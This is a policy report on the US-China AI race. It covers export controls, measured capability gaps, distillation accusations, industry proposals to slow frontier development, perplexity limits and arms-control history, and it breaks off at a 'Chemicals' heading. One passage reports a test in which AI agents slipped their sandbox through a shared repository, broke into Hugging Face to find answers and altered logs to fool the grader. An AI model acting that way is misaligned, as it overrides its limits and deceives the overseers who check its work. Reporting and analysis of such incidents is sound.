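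China's other reply has been to build its own chips. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200 to its effort to develop its own technology, and said Chinese chips were probably many years behind. His remarks, reported in the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, are those of an official defending his government's policy. A simpler possible cause of the weak orders is that Chinese companies could rent chips in Southeast Asia until that month, so they had less need to import the H200. If the new rule works, orders over the following year should help show which explanation is right.

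### How far behind is China?

The size of the American lead matters for any plan to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. On that reasoning, an eighteen-month lead would allow a much longer pause than a three-month lead.

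Several groups measure the gap as the time since the leading models reached the trailing models' current level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Another Epoch AI dataset compares the two countries directly. The British and American governments report their own tests in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). President Trump gave his own estimate after the September summit.

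| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, which is Chinese, against the best public closed model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight against closed models, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight against closed models in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models against closed models in cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
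| Epoch AI | Chinese against American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| NIST, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the frontier | 8 months |
| Trump, September 2026 | Not specified | 12–18 months |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably closer to what users experience. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar correction for a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. He put it about six months behind, whereas Raschka's method gives 95 days.

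Estimates of the gap also depend on the method of counting. New models arrive in jumps, so a trailing model's score usually falls between those of two leading models. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three solutions: counting from the leading model just above, counting from the one just below, or fitting smooth curves to both groups. Raschka counts from the first closed model to match or beat the score, which tends to make the gap look small. If the frontier jumps from 300 points to 340 on day 100 and a rival reaches 305 on day 150, this method puts the rival 50 days behind, even though the frontier had reached 300 points long before.

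The answer also depends on the date of measurement. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. On 23 October, when it became available online, the gap would have been only 52 days. Measuring the gap in points can give a different impression. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 when it appeared, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google and behind only one from Anthropic, at 58.

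Trump said that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", but gave no basis for the figure. None of the recent measurements comes close to that, though the gap did reach 14 months at one point since 2023. Every test in the table covers only public models, so he could be right if American companies are holding back much stronger ones. He used the figure to argue against opening up American AI to China, while others cite a small lead as the reason not to slow down.

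Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes the same pattern in Washington. People there told her that the US would be more comfortable slowing down if it had a larger lead, but nobody could say how large. She argues that signs of Chinese strength in other areas feed the fear of losing, even while Chinese models remain months behind. She also argues that many observers mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

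### Compute and spending

American companies have used far more computing power to train their largest models. Epoch AI estimates it in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a training run. Its figures for models released between July 2025 and January 2026 include:

| Model | Country | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | United States | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | United States | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
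| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | China | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | China | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

On these estimates, GPT-5 took about four times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, and Grok 4 took about 33 times as much as Qwen3-Max. These ratios are rough, because Epoch AI rates its estimates for all three models as speculative. It rates its estimate for Kimi K2.5 as likely. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index with less than a tenth of the compute, but it came out almost six months later, and methods had improved in the meantime.

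The same figures help show what the November threshold allows. At 40% of peak speed, a reasonable rate for training, 750 H100s would need about 19 months to train a model like Qwen3-Max and between seven and eight months for one like Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold could therefore still train a model of early 2026 size abroad, but it could not keep up with the frontier that way.

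Comparable figures for spending are harder to find. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) lists Anthropic's recent commitments for computing power, including $35 billion to Lambda, $45 billion to Nscale, more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years and about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX. The most quoted Chinese figure is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model. Comparing them would be misleading, because Anthropic's commitments cover years of computing for a whole company, while DeepSeek's figure covers a single training run.

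### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) in millions of requests. They used shared subscriptions and a grey market of resellers to get around limits on access from China. The agencies call the practice the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

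China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, which supports the ministry's point that the practice is common. But the agencies' complaint is partly about how the Chinese companies got access, and other companies' use of distillation doesn't rebut that.

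The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But according to Epoch AI's data, Sonnet 4.5 was released in late September 2025, eight months after the first version of R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the release date still falls outside the period they give. The advisory's details therefore need checking, though the discrepancy doesn't show that the campaigns never happened.

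Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months distillation saves. The advisory says only that it makes development "significantly shorter". Kimi K3 is a useful case because the agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 reached its score around 9 June 2026, and by 23 July British and American testers had published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Unless Moonshot had access to Fable 5 before its release, it had about six weeks at most to collect answers and train on them. That may be enough time for the final stages of training, but hardly enough to build such a large model from scratch.

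Mowshowitz also thinks that distillation helped K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story". He attributes many of K3's gains to its size, 2.8 trillion parameters, and points out that an unofficial estimate put it exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. But if Chinese companies have been distilling since late 2024, the trend already includes the benefit of distillation, which weakens that last argument.

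### Is Beijing seeking superintelligence?

China's published plans put more weight on using AI widely. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Xi Jinping has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI, and Global Times boasts that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than the American share.

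Chinese companies' model releases also suggest that Beijing does not see itself in a race for a decisive lead. When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, its American competitors get them too. A government that expected a lead of a few months to bring world domination would probably not allow this, and would probably buy every H200 it could get. Neither argument is conclusive, because a country that is behind can gain users and influence by giving its models away, and Beijing may accept weaker chips now to avoid depending on Washington later.

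Some evidence does suggest that Chinese companies are racing. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a starting point and that the goal was superintelligence. Companies that wanted only cheap, useful products would have less reason to build models as large as Kimi K3. The three American agencies also describe distillation as an attempt to close the gap with the American frontier. However, all this shows ambition in companies. The Chinese government probably knows about distillation, but that is not evidence that it ordered a push for superintelligence.

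Beijing has a reason to keep up even if it has no such plan. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that certain countries and organisations could now use AI to find software vulnerabilities at scale, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk. Some Chinese researchers are wary of describing the competition as a race. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) summarises the views of two of them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks that talk of a race increases mistrust and draws attention away from safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes what amounts to a security dilemma over technology.

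China seems to be focused more on spreading AI through its economy without falling too far behind than on building superintelligence as fast as possible. A secret state project to build superintelligence could look the same from outside, at least at first.

American aims are also less clear than the rhetoric suggests. Since 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so an official who promises to lead in it isn't necessarily promising to build systems that far exceed human ability. But the administration is explicitly committed to staying ahead. Trump said in September that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", and he called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead. Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

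American company leaders called for a slowdown that month. Responding to Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Global Times went further and described the proposal as a way to lock in American dominance. Amodei had made that reading easy by asking for continued chip controls in the same essay.

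### Do export controls buy time for safety?

Amodei's case for the controls resembles Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead. Amodei's case holds only if the controls widen the gap and the United States uses the extra time to work on safety.

It is unclear whether the first condition holds. Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and UK AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed since 2025. Neither finding shows a large, steady widening. But the gap might have closed altogether without the export controls. The controls have also never been fully tested, because Chinese companies were renting restricted chips for much of the period.

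The second condition looks less likely to be met. Trump has ruled out slowing down, and Qian found no agreement on how large a lead would be enough. Companies could still use the time to work on safety, but the controls don't require them to.

The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, although it would probably want to do so anyway. If Bessent is right that its chips are many years behind, the controls could hold China back now but eventually leave it less dependent on American technology. Which effect matters more depends on when the most dangerous systems arrive. Chips that China masters in ten years will make little difference if those systems are two or three years away, but if they are fifteen years away, the United States may have lost its leverage by the time it most needs it.

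The controls may make diplomacy harder in the meantime. Lee says Beijing's obvious question for Washington is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to the computing power that frontier AI requires.

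## Do governments or companies set the pace?

The US government can decide which chips Chinese companies may buy, but private companies build America's frontier models and choose how quickly to start on the next ones. In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies asked for a slowdown and the president refused. This disagreement is hard to explain with simple game-theory models in which the United States is a single player.

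### The call for a slowdown

Concern had been building inside the companies for months. In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to control the pace of AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

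On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers during a test. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
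2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He asked for an antitrust waiver, because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back.
3. The United States and its allies try to coordinate with China.

The third step had four levels, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* by the policy writer Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express. The lowest was a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and the highest was a full pause. The middle two were testing before release and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express describes the speed limit.

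OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and said his company would also admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." But Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would do little about Amodei's first concern, because companies can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

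Trump rejected the idea on 13 September, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". The next day he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and called the companies' warnings a hoax. Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Huang also considers the risks overblown. Beijing dismissed the discussion as fearmongering the same day. Forlini (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that many in China saw the proposal as another attempt to contain the country, like the chip controls. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told her that China doesn't need American permission to speed up or slow down.

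### Did the companies want protection?

David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that lock in an early lead by burdening newer rivals. He said a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission, and that the threat of lawsuits already gave it a selfish reason to do so. Sinha answers that liability comes after the damage, and that nobody can insure against a catastrophe.

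The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford to comply with heavy regulation. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated the OpenAI incident, takes no money from AI companies. But it gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

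The charge of protection is most convincing against the antitrust waiver, since an agreement among rivals to slow down could easily become an agreement to share the market. The charge fits Amodei's later proposals less well. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him asking that individual states remain free to pass stricter laws, and that companies remain liable for harm even when they comply with the rules. A company seeking protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite. Sinha also notes that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, which a captured government would be unlikely to do.

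Whatever their motives, the companies are in a similar position to their governments. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as facing a kind of prisoner's dilemma. The stock market adds to the pressure to keep going, and AI shares fell in the week of the proposal.

In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why coordination was difficult when several of the people running the race say that AI could be disastrous for humanity. Four of those people publicly agreed within days, but Sinha observes that none of their endorsements specified a rate of progress.

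On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", meaning AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. The accord names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and none of its four commitments limits how fast the companies may develop AI.

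In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's review overlapped with Anthropic's call for everyone to slow down, so it shows how fast the company was moving at the time, but not that it broke a promise.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Six weeks is a little under half of the three-month lead that Raschka measured over the best open-weight model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of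 slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so a deal with China is probably necessary. If he is right, an agreement among the companies would not be enough to solve the problem.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

An agreement to slow AI development needs a way to measure its pace. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He wanted developers to agree not to cross certain limits until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would need proof of adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

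A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities p that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next:

- Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N
- Perplexity = e raised to the log-perplexity

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Its log-perplexity would be 0.69. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

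OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematics problems for the company. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 to 2.1. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2.

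Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, and this can add a great deal of ability without changing the pretraining score. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with a capability index that Anthropic uses internally, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

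| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have permitted most of the progress that followed. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

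Kaplan also cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. A limit would give developers a reason to want a bad score instead of the good one they normally want. To get it, they could leave out training text that resembles the test, or stop pretraining early and put the spare compute into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks the second option could itself be dangerous, because badly designed rewards teach models to chase scores.

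Even the choice of tokens affects a model's log-perplexity. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 80. The log-perplexity is 0.80 if the model divides the passage into 100 tokens, but 1.00 if it uses 80 longer ones. The model then looks weaker, although its predictions of the passage are just as good. Counting per character would fix this, but a shared test would still need text that no developer had trained on or deliberately avoided.

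These objections rule out perplexity as the only limit, but OpenAI did not propose using it alone. Pachocki himself listed several of the weaknesses and wanted other measurements alongside it. Kaplan prefers tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. A developer could also deliberately produce a poor result on some of those tests, but doing so on all of them would be harder with auditors on site.

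OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about who should enforce a limit. Altman and Brockman want common standards among developers, but Diario TI notes that they do not say who would verify compliance or what the penalty for violations would be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also appeared on 30 November, Amodei calls for legislation. His plan would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.

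### What governments can stop

The US government already has some power over the companies. In June 2026 it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a ban that Garekar says lasted a couple of weeks. Officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and they relied on export-control law because Congress had passed no law on AI safety. The same month, Trump signed an order letting companies decide whether the government would review their new models.

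The government can also ask companies to slow down. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The agency knew about the weaknesses the companies had found because they had chosen to report them to the government, so its influence depended partly on their cooperation. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

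Companies also influence governments. According to Sinha, a proposal for an industry self-regulatory body failed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company called the president. Martin adds that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so slowing the companies would affect the whole economy.

"A contest between two countries" therefore describes chip controls reasonably well, but frontier development poorly. The American government can halt a model when it is alarmed enough. Otherwise the companies set the pace, competing with one another as well as with China.

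### What governments cannot recall

The June suspension could work because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls and can refuse a user. No government can withdraw an open-weight model this way, because it cannot recover every copy. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so Washington probably could not keep a capability from foreigners for long unless Chinese developers stopped releasing such models. Beijing could order them to stop, but the order would not affect models they had already released.

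AI agents can also cross borders without anyone publishing anything. In July 2026 OpenAI tested agents running an unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures how well models exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to isolate them, but the sandboxes shared a software repository, which the agents used to communicate. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, to look for the test's answers. They then altered their activity records to mislead the automated grader.

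Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he warns that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for this timeline. The underlying failure was not unique to OpenAI, as Anthropic has disclosed less severe incidents of its own.

No government ordered the attack on Hugging Face. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American servers, and Washington might have known less about it than OpenAI did. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it would help only if companies told their own governments quickly.

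### What could two governments promise?

A treaty binds the states that sign it, so each government must have the power to make its companies comply. How much power it needs depends on the promise:

| Promise | Who must comply | Power the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons | Its own armed forces | Military orders |
| Report dangerous incidents | Companies, which usually know first | A legal duty to report promptly |
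| Test models before release | Companies | Compulsory testing and a power to block release |
| Keep dangerous weights private | Companies and independent developers | A power to stop publication |
| Limit recursive self-improvement | Companies, before release | Access to unreleased models and a power to stop training |

The United States could make the first promise now, but it has no general federal law for the others. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory testing of models above a threshold of training compute, prompt reporting of safety incidents, and government power to block unsafe releases. Congress would have to choose the threshold carefully. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a threshold at that level would miss them.

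A president could try to do some of this by executive order, but a successor could revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's directive on AI oversight in January 2025. A statute would be harder to reverse and would give Beijing more reason to believe an American promise. It would probably also make the antitrust waiver less important, because companies obeying a legal limit don't need to agree on one among themselves.

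Chinese law regulates the release of models more than American law does. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require security assessments for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion, but exempt research and development that companies don't offer to the public. Beijing can also pressure companies informally, which may be effective, but Washington would be able to verify little of it. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that the two governments have not even settled which models should be tested, or how. A limit on recursive self-improvement would have to cover unreleased models, which China's 2023 rules exempt and American companies submit for review only if they choose.

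## When have rival powers agreed to limit weapons?

A government with full control over its AI companies would still have to convince its rival that they were complying. Rivals have faced this difficulty with almost every kind of weapon, and it may be the main reason they so rarely agree to limit any. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of everything it produced, although rivals could in principle have negotiated the same balance of power for less. They argue that rivals rarely do so because inspections reveal too much. A state can remove the fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors look wherever they like, but access thorough enough to prove that a military base holds no banned weapons can also show an enemy how to attack the base.

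### The price of being inspected

In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other could respond with war or a build-up of its own. Each round of secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the model's discount on future payoffs, the first state keeps its promise if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

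S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war. G is how much better off a state that cheats would be if it got the new weapons than if its rival caught and punished it. The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

Suppose S is 1, G is 5 and k is 0.1. If a round of secret arming has a 10% chance of success, the rival must be able to detect at least 33% of the attempts that haven't yet succeeded. If the chance of success is 20%, the figure rises to 88%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer watching, and so do weapons that would greatly change the balance of power. A cap of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to police than a total ban because a few hidden bombs change the balance less when both sides already have a hundred.

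Spies and satellites are sometimes enough to detect cheating on an arms agreement. Otherwise a state has to allow inspections, and the more they reveal, the better its rival would do in a war. Past a certain point, the rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, no matter how strong the temptation to cheat.

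Their most striking example is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

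### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

Checking is harder still for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Nearly all technology is dual-use to some degree, but political scientists identify two properties that matter for arms control. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and it determines how much inspection an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might see.

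| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear material | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, spacecraft since about 1970 |

States have found it easiest to limit weapons that are recognisable and have few uses. They have verified limits on warships and aircraft through their own intelligence or restricted inspections, which protect their other secrets. They accept intrusive inspections of civilian nuclear plants because these reveal little about the country's army. A technology that is both hard to recognise and widely used falls into a "dead zone", where an agreement needs thorough inspections that neither side can safely allow.

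Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have shown what each craft was for, but American officials feared that they would expose satellites that the country's armed forces and companies relied on.

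### Battleships

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the five countries agreed to stop building such ships for ten years.

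The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage but not a large one.

The same powers could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, so an agreement would have needed inspectors. Inspectors had checked compliance in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to admit them at home. They would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, called the "bareness of the cupboard". British military stocks had run so low that France, if it found out, might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

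Both theories therefore explain well what the treaty covered, but not why it ended. Japan gave notice in December 1934, after the United States and Britain refused it equal tonnage, and the treaty lapsed two years later. Japan left openly, so cheating was not the cause. It then built the *Yamato*, nearly twice the old size limit, and hid the calibre of the ship's guns from American intelligence for years. The Admiralty was therefore probably too confident about what spies could find out when it said in 1932 that there could be "no real doubt" about such matters.

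The treaty saved money on battleships for more than a decade. But it did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead until another treaty in 1930.

### Missiles

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and asked for inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. In 1972 the two countries signed two agreements without inspections. The first, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of missile launchers. The second, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side to two sites for shooting down missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each, so that both remained vulnerable to retaliation.

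Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change, but the missiles had also become easier to tell apart from space rockets. American intelligence reported in 1962 that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and took off from well-known sites above ground. Satellites improved over the same few years that missiles and space rockets grew more distinct, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

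Neither explains why the superpowers wanted limits. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that they used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and advantage at once in the ABM Treaty. Better satellites made an agreement possible, but both governments also had to expect to benefit from it.

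Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. SALT I therefore limited launchers, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on fitting more warheads to each missile.

Shorter-range missiles on trucks were harder to watch, because they could move at night. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on them. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories. The two sides agreed instead to station inspectors at a single missile plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of the others. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all land-based missiles with ranges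 of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, also relied on inspections and limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules.

Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that verified treaties like these arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. Sceptics reply that hostile states cheat on whatever matters to them, and a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) adds that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. The record is mixed. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty. The Reagan administration complained publicly, but Moscow took until 1989 to admit the violation and agree to dismantle the radar.

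The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, and the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### Germs

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows research on germs for peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

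The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed germ weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not acknowledge the programme until 1992.

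Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that the two sides would not have made this agreement, because neither could detect cheating. The most likely explanation is that the United States thought it was giving up very little, meaning that G in the model was small. President Nixon had already ended the American germ weapons programme unilaterally in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made it seem unnecessary. The Soviet leadership evidently disagreed. Rivals can therefore agree to a treaty without verification, but it may restrain only the side that would have held back anyway.

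Negotiators later spent more than six years drafting an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching a determined cheat. Modern biotechnology is in the dead zone, where the theory predicts this kind of objection.

### Chemicals

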